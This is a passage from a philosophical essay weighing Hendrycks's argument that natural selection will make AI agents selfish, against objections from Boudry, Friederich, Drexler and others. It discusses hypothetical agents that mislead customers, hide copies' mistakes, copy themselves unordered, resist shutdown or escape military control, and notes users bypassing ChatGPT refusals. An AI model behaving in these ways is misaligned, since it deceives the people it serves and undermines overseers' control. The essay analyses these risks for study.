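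Models on Hugging Face spread unevenly. Of the eighteen direct offspring of IBM's Granite model, only two had offspring of their own. But a model can spread by being used or by having other models built on it. In the records that Laufer and colleagues collected, the most downloaded model detects explicit images, probably for content moderation, while the one with the most direct offspring was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images. Animals become common only by leaving offspring, whereas a model can run on millions of machines without anyone building on it. Hendrycks's conclusion is about the most *influential* agents. Use is probably the better measure of influence today, while descendants matter more for predicting what later agents will be like.

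P3 also requires that agents spread *because* of how they differ. A model may be popular because its maker is famous, or because a widely used program installs it by default. Download counts can't separate these causes from the model's quality. That would require comparing models that differ in the trait of interest but are alike in most other respects, including who published them. Still, it's hard to believe that accuracy and price have no effect on adoption. P3 is true because buyers have an incentive to choose accurate, cheap agents. Only an agent that multiplied without buyers would need a different explanation.

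### The unit of selection

Hendrycks defines fitness as the degree to which "an AI system" propagates. "An AI system" could refer to several things, and different people or processes determine which of them become common.

| Unit | What differs | What carries over | Who or what determines which become common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in training | The numbers inside the model | The last setting, slightly adjusted | The training algorithm, using a measure the developer sets |
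| Released models | Architecture, data, behavior | Whatever developers reuse | Developers and the people who download models |
| Products | Model, instructions, price | Most of the previous version | Deployers and their customers |
| Running agents | Task, permissions, saved notes | The model and instructions, and notes if someone keeps them | Usually whoever starts and stops them |

The engineer Eric Drexler bases an objection on this difference in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He argues that biological evolution tests whole organisms, which survive to reproduce or don't, so an animal's features exist because they aided reproduction or accompanied others that did. In machine learning, selection acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures. Developers want parameters that reduce errors on training tasks and architectures that learn efficiently, and they don't score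 systems on how long they last.

Drexler is right about training. Gradient descent, the usual method, repeatedly adjusts one set of parameters in the direction that reduces error. As he notes, even a poor intermediate state provides information about how to adjust the parameters next, while an organism that dies young contributes nothing. This process has no population of rivals, so P3 does not apply to it. A developer may also train several variants and keep the best. This is selection, but the developer chooses the score used to rank them.

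In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes Drexler's point to dismiss talk of deceptive models. He says genes can be described as having interests because their future frequency depends on what they do. He argues that a deployed language model has no such stake, since nothing about its future propagation depends on how well it deceives anyone.

Boudry's claim that this kind of feedback loop is missing goes too far. The insurer in the earlier example chose agents by how quickly they finished calls, and the quickest ones misled callers about their right to appeal. If the insurer orders more of these agents and the vendor builds its next version from them, deception has led to more copies and to descendants. That is a feedback loop, even though it runs through people who don't know about the deception.

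Drexler's own essay allows for selection among whole systems. He writes that people deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes, and he compares this to the breeding of domestic animals. In a footnote, he also warns that economic pressures on AI and corporate entities could produce self-preserving behavior. Whole systems face selection when developers withdraw a model or customers cancel a contract. But his objection still holds in part, because if people select agents for usefulness, one cannot assume the agents will have the drives that selection for survival gave to animals.

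The choice of unit also matters for running agents. A deployer may start a thousand copies of an agent in the morning and stop them all by noon, even as the model becomes more common. An agent that kept running after its task was done would leave no more successors than the others, unless something from it, such as its saved notes, passed to later agents. Drexler adds that many products now combine dozens of models that run briefly and then stop, so it may be unclear which entity is supposed to persist.

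Hendrycks could answer that information is what persists, as when a worker bee dies defending a hive that carries the same genes. But a model whose running copies stop promptly might be cheaper to use and therefore spread further. So a model's spread is poor evidence that its running copies will protect themselves.

### Large redesigns and borrowing

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that populations can be more or less Darwinian. He placed them in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how much their success depends on their own features, and how smoothly fitness changes when a trait changes slightly. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply without mutating.

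Boudry and Friederich use this scheme to argue that AI development is far from the central cases. In cells with a nucleus, copying generally leaves at most one mutation per ten billion base pairs. AI developers change their models on purpose and sometimes replace a whole design at once. They can do this because they can partly predict what a change will do, as aircraft designers can from aerodynamics. Natural selection usually has to reach a new design through small steps, each good enough to survive. Engineers can skip intermediate designs that work badly, so a forecast based on gradual improvement may miss where AI designs are going.

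Hendrycks answers part of this by saying that fast change only means many generations in a short time, with each still resembling the one before. That answer works for a long series of small updates but is weaker for a redesign, where the new agent may resemble the old one in its training data but hardly at all in how it treats its users.

Developers also borrow from one another. Drexler remarks that bats will never share the wings that birds evolved, whereas one laboratory can read about another's invention and adopt it. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" as lineages mix in this way. This is doubtful as a general rule, because bacteria often exchange genes, as Boudry and Friederich mention, and antibiotic resistance spreads among bacteria through both gene exchange and selection.

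Borrowing does change which traits spread together. Suppose a developer invents a memory technique that makes its agents more reliable, and the same agents happen to exaggerate their results. Rivals who read about the technique and build it themselves get the reliability without the exaggeration. Rivals who fine-tune the agents' published weights probably get both. Training on the agents' answers is an intermediate case, because developers can filter out visible exaggeration, but subliminal learning shows that filtering sometimes fails to remove a trait.

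An unseen by-product is thus more likely to persist when developers copy weights than when they copy ideas. Hugging Face family trees record where developers have copied weights, mostly through fine-tuning and quantization. Laufer and colleagues found that merges, which combine the weights of two or more parents, are much rarer. The trees don't record ideas that developers picked up from papers, so they probably make AI lineages look more separate than they are.

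### Browsers and the certainty of selection

Hendrycks concludes that because evolution by natural selection is assured given basic conditions, the only open question is how intense it will be, "rather than whether catastrophic risk factors will emerge at all." If P1 to P3 are true, it is reasonable to expect selection, but it does not follow that catastrophic risk factors will emerge, as his example of web browsers shows.

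Browsers met Lewontin's conditions and had the features that Hendrycks says make selection intense. Companies competed fiercely, and by his account browsers now evolve weekly through bug fixes and security patches. Yet browsers did not become selfish in the ordinary sense. The features that spread were tabs, video, extensions, and blockers that protect users from advertisers' pop-ups.

One browser did have a trait like those he fears. Microsoft chose to make Internet Explorer hard to remove, and some websites required it. This may have prolonged its dominance, but people eventually stopped using it. Microsoft retired it in 2022 and now promotes Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

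Hendrycks could say that Chrome is selfish in his propagation sense, because it spread its own information at the expense of its rivals. That is true, but it shows how little his conclusion claims on the weak reading. He could also say that browsers are not agents. He writes that Darwinism becomes worrying when it acts on things that behave flexibly and influence the world directly, and a browser can't plan to mislead anyone. This is a fair reason to worry more about agents than about browsers. But the danger then lies in what agents can do, and we can't infer from Lewontin's conditions whether buyers, developers or anything else will favor the agents that do it. Boudry makes the same complaint in Quillette, arguing that selection does not imply selfishness because everything depends on the pressures and on who controls reproduction.

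More intense selection doesn't necessarily favor the trait that Hendrycks fears either. Among the hundred agents, the share of lax agents fell from 20 to 11 percent in a year if customers expanded the strict ones by 20 percent a quarter. If selection is twice as strong, with customers expanding the strict agents by 40 percent a quarter, the lax share falls to 6 percent.

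## Does selection make agents selfish?

If selection can favor docility as easily as ruthlessness, Hendrycks needs a separate reason to expect ruthlessness. He gives one in P4, where he claims that natural selection gives rise to selfish behavior and that the mechanisms that sometimes lead animals to help one another will not lead AIs to help people. His evidence for the first claim comes from wild animals.

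### Lions, cuckoos and liver flukes

Hendrycks describes male lions killing other males' cubs, which by one estimate accounts for a quarter of all cub deaths. He also describes the common cuckoo, which lays eggs that other birds mistake for their own. The hosts raise the chick, leaving the cuckoo time to find more food and lay more eggs. Another example is the lancet liver fluke, a cattle parasite that first infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it.

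Natural selection is blind, in that no one with foresight decides which individuals reproduce. It favors any inherited trait that leads to more descendants, and taking food, care or mates from others often does. The animals harmed can't control how many offspring the animals that harm them leave. A lioness can't limit how many sons a cub-killing male has. Host birds may throw out cuckoo eggs that look different from their own, but the cuckoos whose eggs match best go on breeding.

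Hendrycks also draws on the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith to explain why generosity is hard to sustain. Suppose that helping lowers an animal's reproductive success by one unit and raises the recipient's by three. If every animal helps once and receives help once, each gains two units. An animal that accepts help and gives none gains three, so animals like it become more common, although a population made up entirely of them gains nothing.

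This reasoning applies to software too. In Tierra, a computer environment, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry reports in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that over many generations without human oversight, Tierra produces parasites, parasites of those parasites, and deception. Both sides therefore accept that blind selection can make programs selfish.

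### Breeding satisfies the same conditions

In their reply in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) compare AI systems with animals that people breed. Lewontin's conditions don't depend on who or what does the selecting, so selective breeding satisfies them just as selection by a cold winter does.

Darwin introduced natural selection by first describing breeding. He began *On the Origin of Species* with methodical selection, in which a breeder chooses animals to produce an intended result. He then discussed unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals or plants they like best and the breed changes without a plan. After that he turned to nature, where nobody chooses. He wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", while nature selects for the good of the organism itself, a difference that matters for AI.

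Boudry and Friederich use the usual biological test for domestication, which is whether humans control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, since most of them choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case, because breeders have selected many kinds for meekness and obedience, and owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least keep it from breeding. Dogs vary, pups take after their parents, and some dogs leave more pups because of their temperament, so all three conditions hold, yet the result is close to the opposite of selfishness.

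The outcome of Maynard Smith's argument changes when a breeder controls which animals mate. An animal that takes help and gives none still gains three units of food or safety, but it leaves no offspring if the breeder refuses to let it mate. Selection favors exploiting others only if the exploiter gets to reproduce. A deployer who can cancel an AI agent is in the breeder's position if she notices what the agent is doing and objects.

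Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks shifts between two senses of "natural selection". He uses the minimal sense, which includes breeding, to show that selection will act on AI, but he relies on animals like lions and cuckoos, which evolved without breeders, to predict what selection will produce. Showing that AI meets the minimal conditions does not support the prediction, because dogs meet them too, and breeding made dogs obedient.

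The objection is compatible with calling breeding a form of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich regard that as a merely verbal question, and the broad usage has respectable support. *The causes of COVID-19*, an article on evolution and public health, quotes the philosopher Robert Brandon's view that artificial selection is one type of natural selection. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance*, argue that Darwin's comparison was more than a teaching device, since he was generalizing from what breeders had done. But if the category includes both spaniels and lions, general claims about it have to be true of spaniels too.

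### Where AI agents stand now

People still decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. Developers also have reasons to remove models that show signs of deceit or dominance-seeking, so such models are at a reproductive disadvantage, other things being equal.

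Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They think some current techniques are moving toward ecosystem scenarios. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry answers that human designers chose the coding tests, and that scores on those tests largely determine which agents are picked for modification.

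Boudry is right about who sets the criterion, but a person who sets a test and lets a program apply it thousands of times knows less about the winners than a dog breeder who lives with her animals. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) object that regulators will find the line between breeder and ecosystem hard to use until someone makes it measurable. The same is true of "domestication". A regulator would want to know, for instance, how many new agents a system may create before a person has to look at one.

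### What breeders fail to notice

Darwin's unconscious selection is a problem for Boudry and Friederich, because it shows that people can control which individuals breed without controlling, or even knowing, which traits they spread. They acknowledge this. Plant breeders who knew nothing of genetics sometimes produced poisonous crops when a dormant gene became active again, as often happened with potatoes. AI developers who don't understand how their models work internally are in a similar position.

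Boudry and Friederich deny that this ignorance makes selection blind in the way that favors selfishness. They are mostly right. A breeder who can't see a trait doesn't select against it, but she doesn't select for it either unless it comes with something she can see. In the insurer example, false statements to callers spread because they shortened calls and managers measured call length. Anyone arguing that selection favors an unseen selfish trait has to identify a connection of this kind, because ignorance alone would let generous traits through as easily as selfish ones.

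*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) gives another reason why breeding may go wrong. It argues that people will inevitably evaluate complex AI systems "phenotypically", by what the systems do, and that this limits the chance of finding rare catastrophic failures. For example, if an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks will miss the failure about 90 percent of the time. But a failure that never occurs in testing gives the agent no advantage in testing, so selection does not make it more common. The argument is therefore a good reason to be careful about deployment, but it gives little support to P4.

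They had objected earlier, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that people breed animals for traits that don't affect how controllable they are, such as fur color or the taste of milk, while AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which could close the gap that lets people stay in control. Dogs are an exception, because people breed them for obedience. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves. Still, the objection doesn't establish P4. It gives a reason to expect more capable agents that are harder to stop if something goes wrong, but no reason to expect them to put their own interests first.

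Animal breeders had a disadvantage that AI developers may lack. Their animals inherited an instinct for self-preservation from wild ancestors, and breeding has only partly removed it. Boudry notes that after thousands of years of domestication, dogs occasionally bite, and sheep and pigs still struggle when someone tries to slaughter them. AI models have no wild ancestors, but they do learn from human writing, to which Boudry himself attributes some apparently deceptive output. Developers may therefore still have unwanted tendencies to remove, even if selection among AIs didn't produce them.

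### Domesticated does not mean safe

Boudry and Friederich warn that an AI can be both domesticated and dangerous. If an army develops AI systems to attack an enemy and keeps the most lethal, it controls their reproduction completely. Breeders have likewise selected some dogs for viciousness, and these dogs sometimes attack their owners.

But a buyer who wants a fierce dog usually wants it to be fierce toward other people. A state may buy robots that kill any target it names, but it has no use for robots that kill their own commanders. Similarly, competition could spread an agent that cheats a firm's customers, because the firm profits, but the firm would have good reason to drop an agent that embezzled from it. Hendrycks moves easily from ruthlessness on behalf of an operator to ruthlessness against the operator, but competition among operators gives much more reason to expect the first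 than the second.

Müller and his co-authors made a related objection to the domestication argument. They wrote that many people copy and modify models in open markets, and that even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement and a criminal for offensive capability. Boudry replies that selection by many different people is still domestication. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties through countless separate decisions, and he thinks varied aims make AIs less likely to all converge on one selfish type. He compares agents selected for engagement to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive for profit.

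That answer correctly identifies whose wants are responsible, and so whom a law should address. The point about variety is less secure. Ten thousand firms may have different tastes in tone and design but all want higher profits, and if cheating customers is profitable, their agents could converge on cheating. Müller and his co-authors propose a much stricter approach. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they recommend that AI "reproduction" stay under absolute and complete centralized human control. This would stop copying that nobody wants, but the people in control would still need good aims.

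### A definition that covers lapdogs

Hendrycks could respond that lapdogs *are* selfish in his propagation sense. People breed more cocker spaniels because they find the floppy ears cute, so the genes for floppy ears spread. Other dogs lose the homes that the spaniels get. Boudry and Friederich joke that spaniel genes are cleverly manipulating human breeders.

In this sense, P4 is almost true by definition, since the traits that selection favors are those that increase their carriers' spread. Hendrycks also counts helping similar individuals as selfish, which leaves even fewer exceptions. An unselfish agent would have to reduce the spread of its own kind of information to benefit something unlike it, and such agents will tend to become rarer.

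Only the phrase "often at the expense of others" adds anything to Hendrycks's definition, and it adds little. An AI that takes over a clerk's job spreads at the clerk's expense, but the typewriter also spread at the expense of people who copied documents by hand. The clerk's loss is real, but it is the ordinary result of an employer's wish to save money, and we can't infer from it whether the AI would resist being switched off.

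Boudry and Friederich think selfish-gene language helps explain traits when nobody is doing the selecting, as when a superstition or an irritating tune spreads without benefiting its carriers. When there is a breeder, they think the breeder's wants explain the outcome better. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are less sure that the two cases can be separated, and ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose or cannabis for more THC. That is a fair question about addiction, but a seller who strengthens a drug because customers will buy more of it is acting on an incentive, whether or not the plant controls people.

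### Hendrycks's answer on artificial selection

Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. In an appendix, he argues that artificial selection "does not easily thwart" natural selection, and gives several reasons. These reasons support different conclusions, so they should be judged separately.

Some of these reasons concern the limits of training. Developers can reward the wrong behavior by accident, and an agent that understands its situation may hide selfish traits from them. The first describes an unseen by-product of training, which can occur in a single system with no rivals. The second assumes that the agent already has selfish traits, so it could explain why developers fail to remove them but not how selection produced them. Boudry and Friederich also object that this is circular, and add that a genuinely Darwinian version of the argument would need selfishness to build up over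 many generations without an effective response from the designers.

Hendrycks also argues that selecting against selfishness may make agents less fit, so that other people will build agents that are "more selfish and more fit". The claim about fitness is what P4 has to establish. The rest of the argument is about other developers' motives. They will build ruthless agents if customers pay for them or if the developers want the results themselves. This incentive argument is plausible where the harm falls on outsiders, but it does not show that a developer gains by building an agent that will work against its buyer.

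Another of Hendrycks's reasons is that people may act too late. Once agents are part of many systems, replacing them could be like trying to shut down the internet to design a safer one. He calls this a collective action problem: everyone might be better off if all contributed to the change, but each would rather leave it to the others. The argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on inheritance. An old payroll program can survive for decades because replacing it is expensive, even if its users dislike it and no later program is based on it.

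Hendrycks argues that anyone who considers natural selection negligible must show either that it will not occur at all or that adaptation will be slow, agents few and competition weak. This does not answer the domestication objection, because Boudry and Friederich dispute who does the selecting and what they select for, and could accept any estimate of how strong selection is.

His remaining claim is that competition drives people's choice of agents, since a firm that insists on the safer agent may lose to one that doesn't. Fear of losing explains why a firm would choose the less safe agent, unless firms with safer agents are actually failing and ruthless ones are replacing them. In either case, competition rewards what makes money for the firm. That may include an agent's indifference to the public, but competition will usually punish disloyalty to the firm if the firm can detect it.

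Hendrycks's reasons therefore give decent support to the claim that people will lack the knowledge or the incentive to choose the safest agents, but they don't show that selection in general makes agents selfish. In the ordinary sense of "selfish", the first part of P4 is well supported for blind selection but unsupported for selection that people control. P4 can't be used to answer the separate question of whether AI agents could escape human control of copying.

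### Cowen's reply and the model he asked for

In an April 2023 reply on Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen listed two ideas that he wanted any model of the argument to include. One was that people will copy the AIs that please them, as they already did by preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He thought the amount of ruthlessness they look for would depend on the context, and wondered whether finance bots would end the world.

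His other idea was to use principal-agent contracts with AIs. In economics, a principal hires an agent to act for her. She cannot fully observe what the agent does, but she can tie his reward to the result. Suppose a landowner cannot watch her farmer. The harvest is worth 100 if he works hard and 60 if he doesn't, and he minds the effort of hard work as much as losing 20. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to work hard. Suppose she instead charges him a fixed rent of 70 and lets him keep the harvest. He then comes out 10 ahead if he works hard (100 − 70 − 20) and loses 10 if he doesn't (60 − 70).

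Suppose the harvest also depends on the weather. A risk-neutral farmer, who cares only about his average income, will still accept the fixed rent. The landowner then does as well as if she could watch him work, which economists call the first-best result. A risk-averse farmer will want her to share the losses of a bad year, but sharing them weakens his reason to work, so he will shirk somewhat. Cowen thinks AIs might be like either farmer, and that even risk-averse ones would do a fair amount of work in many cases. If they shirked completely, people might stop investing in them.

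The two ideas answer different arguments. Copying what pleases us is a form of selection by people. A contract works through incentives and would be just as useful with a single AI that had no ancestors or rivals. It requires that the AI want something people can give or withhold, and that people can measure the result, but these conditions may not hold. An agent that owns nothing also cannot make a fixed payment when results are poor. With today's systems, developers can usually retrain the agent, which is simpler than bargaining with it.

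Cowen also found Hendrycks's discussion of incentives thin. Hendrycks describes a dog in Paris that was given steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. He also describes a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi that led people to breed them. Cowen called these examples anomalous and thought the cobra story was probably false. Hendrycks has a better example, an AI agent in a boat-racing game that circled the same three targets for points and never finished the course. It shows that a reward can produce behavior its designers didn't want, but the agent learned that behavior from its score, without selection among a population of selfish agents.

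Nobody needs advanced mathematics to begin the model that Cowen requested. For each type of agent, let *o* be the number of new copies that choosers order per existing agent in a quarter, *c* the number that agents make without orders, and *d* the share that people shut down. The number of agents of that type then changes from one quarter to the next as follows:

n(next quarter) = n(this quarter) × (1 + o + c − d)

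In an invented example, a market starts with equal numbers of loyal agents and agents that are selfish in the ordinary sense. Each quarter, choosers order 25 new copies for every 100 loyal agents and shut down 5, so the number of loyal agents grows by 20 percent. For every 100 selfish agents, they order only 15 copies and shut down 10, so the number of selfish agents grows by 5 percent. After a year, the selfish share has fallen from 50 to 37 percent. If every 100 selfish agents also make 20 copies of themselves each quarter without orders, their number grows by 25 percent a quarter and their share rises to 54 percent after a year, even though choosers order fewer of them and shut down more.

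The disagreement is over the values of *o*, *d* and *c*. Cowen's first idea concerns *o*, and Boudry and Friederich hold that *c* is currently zero. Hendrycks's argument requires selfish agents to have a higher *o* because they seem more useful or profitable, a lower *d* because they are hard to remove, or a *c* above zero. P4 does not establish any of these conditions, which depend on his later premises about constraints, deception and self-preservation.

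A serious model would have to explain where the values come from by specifying what choosers want, what they can observe, and how much of the harm they bear themselves. It would also have to let developers redesign agents, since a loyal agent can become selfish, or the reverse, without any change in the number of agents. And it would have to let people's control over orders and shutdowns change as they hand over more decisions. Cowen limited both of his ideas to an early period, and a model could help show what might end that period.

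### Reciprocity

The second part of P4 concerns what restrains selfishness in nature. Vampire bats feed members of their group that have found no blood that night, and worker ants spend their lives serving the colony and never reproduce. Hendrycks examines the mechanisms behind such behavior and argues that they will not protect people from AIs. Even if he is right about every mechanism, he has shown only that certain restraints are missing, and he must still show what would make the agents selfish.

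Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favor. If the giver loses *c* by helping, gains *b* from a returned favor, and has probability *p* of getting one, helping benefits the giver on average when p × b is greater than c. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, *p* must be above one third. Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, since third parties are more willing to help someone known to be helpful. Hendrycks thinks both could operate between AIs, and between people and AIs of similar ability, but expects them to fail once AIs are far more capable than people. He observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer.

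This argument does not need evolution. It can be restated as a claim about bargaining power: an AI that pursues its own ends will have reason to cooperate with people only while they can give it something it wants or do something to it that it wants to avoid. A single AI that could calculate its own interests would face the same choice as one whose ancestors had evolved a habit of trading favors.

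The comparison with ravens has a weakness, because bargaining power does not depend only on ability. A landlord who knows nothing about farming can collect rent as long as courts enforce his title to the land. Similarly, people who own the data centers and can cut off the electricity have bargaining power even if every AI is cleverer than they are. Hendrycks's prediction therefore depends on his reasons for thinking that people will give up that control.

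He separately considers the hope that intelligent AIs will become moral through reasoning. He argues that this would protect people only if moral claims can be true or false, reason can discover which are true, the true ones turn out to be good for humans, and AIs act on them. His caution is reasonable, but here too he is discussing what an agent might conclude and choose to do, which doesn't involve selection.

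### Kin selection and Hamilton's rule

Kin selection is different. A gazelle that spots a lion may call out and warn the herd, at some risk to itself. If the animals it saves are relatives, they may carry the same gene for calling, so the gene can spread even if some callers die. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition for this, now known as Hamilton's rule. Selection favors an altruistic act when

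r × B > C

where C is the cost to the altruist and B the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. If calling costs the gazelle one offspring and gives its siblings three more between them, then r × B is 1.5 and selection favors the call. If it gives the three extra offspring to cousins instead, r × B is 0.375 and selection does not.

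Hendrycks states the rule backwards. He writes that kin selection happens only when "the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness", but the ratio has to be less than relatedness. The mistake remains in the revised version of July 2023. In the gazelle example the ratio is one third, so his wording would rule out the call to siblings and allow the one to cousins. It would even allow sacrifices for strangers, since any positive ratio is greater than a relatedness of zero. This is evidently a slip, because he goes on to argue the opposite. His conclusion that kin selection won't make AIs kind to people follows from the correct rule, because no benefit to humans is large enough to satisfy it if relatedness is zero.

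He also predicts that kin selection will make AIs favor one another over us. This doesn't necessarily follow. In Hamilton's rule, r measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the gene in question, not how similar the two individuals are overall. If nearly all agents ran the same model, two picked at random would be no more alike than average, so kin selection would not favor special loyalty between them. If several models were competing, copies of one model would be close kin compared with copies of another. Selection could then favor loyalty among those copies and hostility to rival AIs as well as to people.

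Even then, the benefit has to be additional copies of the model. Suppose the insurer uses two agents that run the same model, and one hides the other's mistakes. This spreads the model only if the insurer sees the clean record and orders more copies. The tendency to cover for copies would also have to survive each round of retraining, and the evidence that dispositions are inherited this way is weak.

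Kin selection can't be restated as an incentive argument, because it depends on who carries which gene and how many descendants they leave. Agents might favor their copies for a different reason, if each had a goal of its own and worked out that its copies shared it. Unrelated agents with the same goal could form an alliance through the same reasoning. Such alliances might be dangerous, but Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect them.

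### Group selection

In group selection, groups compete, and traits that harm the individuals that have them may spread because they help the group. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat most other tribes. Hendrycks expects this process to favor groups made up only of AIs, unless humans add value to the groups they belong to. He also warns that it makes members kind to their own group but cruel to others. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate with their own troop and attack other troops.

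Whether humans add value again depends on their bargaining power or their usefulness. The rest of the argument requires groups that grow, fail and pass on their character to later groups. The obvious candidates today are companies and armies, which contain both people and AIs. An insurer's AI agents, for example, belong to the same group as its managers and owners, and compete with the agents and managers of other insurers.

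If selection among such groups is strong, it should favor agents that serve their own organization well, including the people who run it, and that treat outsiders badly when that benefits the organization. Hendrycks's picture of AIs united against humans requires AIs to form one group and people another. Unlike chimpanzees, which are born into their troops, agents are grouped by who owns them and who gives them orders, for as long as people can enforce that ownership or those orders.

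## Competition, weaker safeguards and the transfer of decisions to AI

People can enforce their ownership of AI agents only if they keep some check on the agents and make some decisions themselves. Hendrycks's fifth premise (P5) is that competition makes firms and states weaken safeguards and hand decisions to AI. Much of this is true, but nearly all the evidence for it is about what executives, generals and researchers want. Natural selection matters only for the claim that competition eliminates firms and states that hold back, and there is little evidence for that so far.

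### Cheaper work, fewer checks and less transparent software

Hendrycks expects companies to delegate as much as they can, because AIs will be cheaper, more efficient and more reliable than human workers. An executive would want to lower her costs by giving claims handling to an agent even if she had no competitors, since a monopolist keeps whatever it saves. Competition makes the choice more urgent, because a rival that automates first can cut its prices and take her customers.

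"Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" compares a company that refuses to automate with a clothing maker that insists on manual looms. But the clothing maker may buy power looms once it sees its rivals' prices. Selection among firms would explain the shift to power looms only if the clothing maker went bankrupt instead of buying them.

The managers in Hendrycks's story also stop checking their agents after months without a mistake. This can be sensible. If checking a decision costs $2 and an ordinary error costs $500, checking saves money only if the agent makes errors in more than 0.4 percent of its decisions. After 1,000 decisions without an error, the manager can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.3 percent.

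The same record provides almost no evidence about rare disasters. If one decision in a million loses $10 million, the average loss is $10 per decision, and a check that reliably caught the disaster would be worth five times its cost. A manager who wants to save money may stop checking because she wrongly infers from the absence of small errors that large ones won't happen. She may also understand the danger and stop anyway, if most of the loss would fall on other people. Neither explanation requires a population of agents or managers.

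Hendrycks cites as historical evidence the move from symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, to deep learning, in which a program learns for itself and even its makers struggle to explain its decisions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching over 200 million moves a second. People could inspect its rules, but it could play only chess. AlphaZero, a deep learning program of the 2010s, started with only the rules of the game and practiced against itself. Within two hours it was beating typical human players, and the same method produced a program that could beat the best Go players.

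Researchers wanted more capable programs, and most of them accepted that these would be opaque. Hendrycks writes that people gave up this control "voluntarily", and he blames the competition to build the most impressive models. Competition probably sped up the change, but a laboratory without rivals would also have had to switch to opaque methods to win at Go. The field might have changed partly through selection, if researchers who preferred transparent methods lost their funding and others took their place. Hendrycks offers no evidence of how often that happened.

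The history also provides little evidence about other kinds of safeguards. Deep Blue could only play chess, so it didn't need to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT refuse them, but users found ways around the restrictions within days. Developers made their software less transparent and more capable, then added safeguards that earlier programs hadn't needed.

### A 10 percent chance of losing control

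Hendrycks's starkest case is a hypothetical war in which leaders estimate that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them. If the leaders refuse while the enemy goes ahead, they are certain to lose. Hendrycks concludes that rational actors may take the risk, even though everyone could die as a result.

Whether the gamble is rational depends on how bad the leader thinks each outcome is. Let W be the harm from defeat and L the harm from losing control, and count victory as zero harm. If the weapons have a 10 percent chance of escaping control and otherwise guarantee victory, deploying them has an expected harm of 0.1 × L, while refusing leads to a harm of W. Deploying is therefore rational when L is less than 10W.

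If she expects the enemy to exterminate her people, L may be no greater than W, and she should deploy. But if she expects defeat to kill 2 percent of them and loss of control to kill them all, loss of control would kill fifty times as many, and she should refuse. Most defeats in history have been far less than a tenth as bad as human extinction.

The threshold also falls if the weapons don't guarantee victory. The enemy has them too, so an even chance of winning seems more realistic for equally strong sides. The average loss from deploying is then 0.1 × L plus 0.45 × W, and deploying is worthwhile only if L is less than 5.5W.

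When L is above the threshold, leaders might still deploy for other reasons. A leader may underestimate the danger. If she believes the risk is 1 percent rather than 10, she will accept an L of up to 100W in the original example. Or she may care mainly about herself and expect the victors to execute her, so her own loss is the same whether she is defeated or everyone dies. Both explanations still depend on what leaders know and want.

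Selection offers a different explanation. States whose leaders refuse to deploy might lose their wars and disappear, leaving only states whose leaders deploy. But a state that ran a 10 percent risk of losing control in each war would have only about a 48 percent chance of still being in control after seven wars (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). And if losing control kills everyone, no states remain among which recklessness can spread. Selection would have to act earlier, through smaller gambles that a state can lose and survive, such as automated air defense. That is possible, but there are few states, they rarely disappear, and generals can copy a victorious army, so its practices can spread without selection.

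The argument that competition leads to disaster is more convincing when the enemy also chooses whether to deploy. Suppose two equally strong countries face this decision, W is 100 and L is 400, and both bear the full cost if either loses control. If neither deploys, each has an even chance of defeat and an expected cost of 50. If only one deploys, its expected cost falls to 40 and the other's rises to 130. If both deploy, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 percent, and each country's expected cost is about 117.

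Each leader does better by deploying, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had deployed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It supports P5 even though neither leader misjudges the odds and nobody has eliminated more cautious leaders. Hendrycks describes an AI arms race as a collective action problem, which is enough to explain his example.

### The race to build the first powerful AI

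In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a formal model to show how competition can weaken safeguards. A decade later, Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had no such model.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is large, capability matters more than the advantage a team can gain by skipping precautions.

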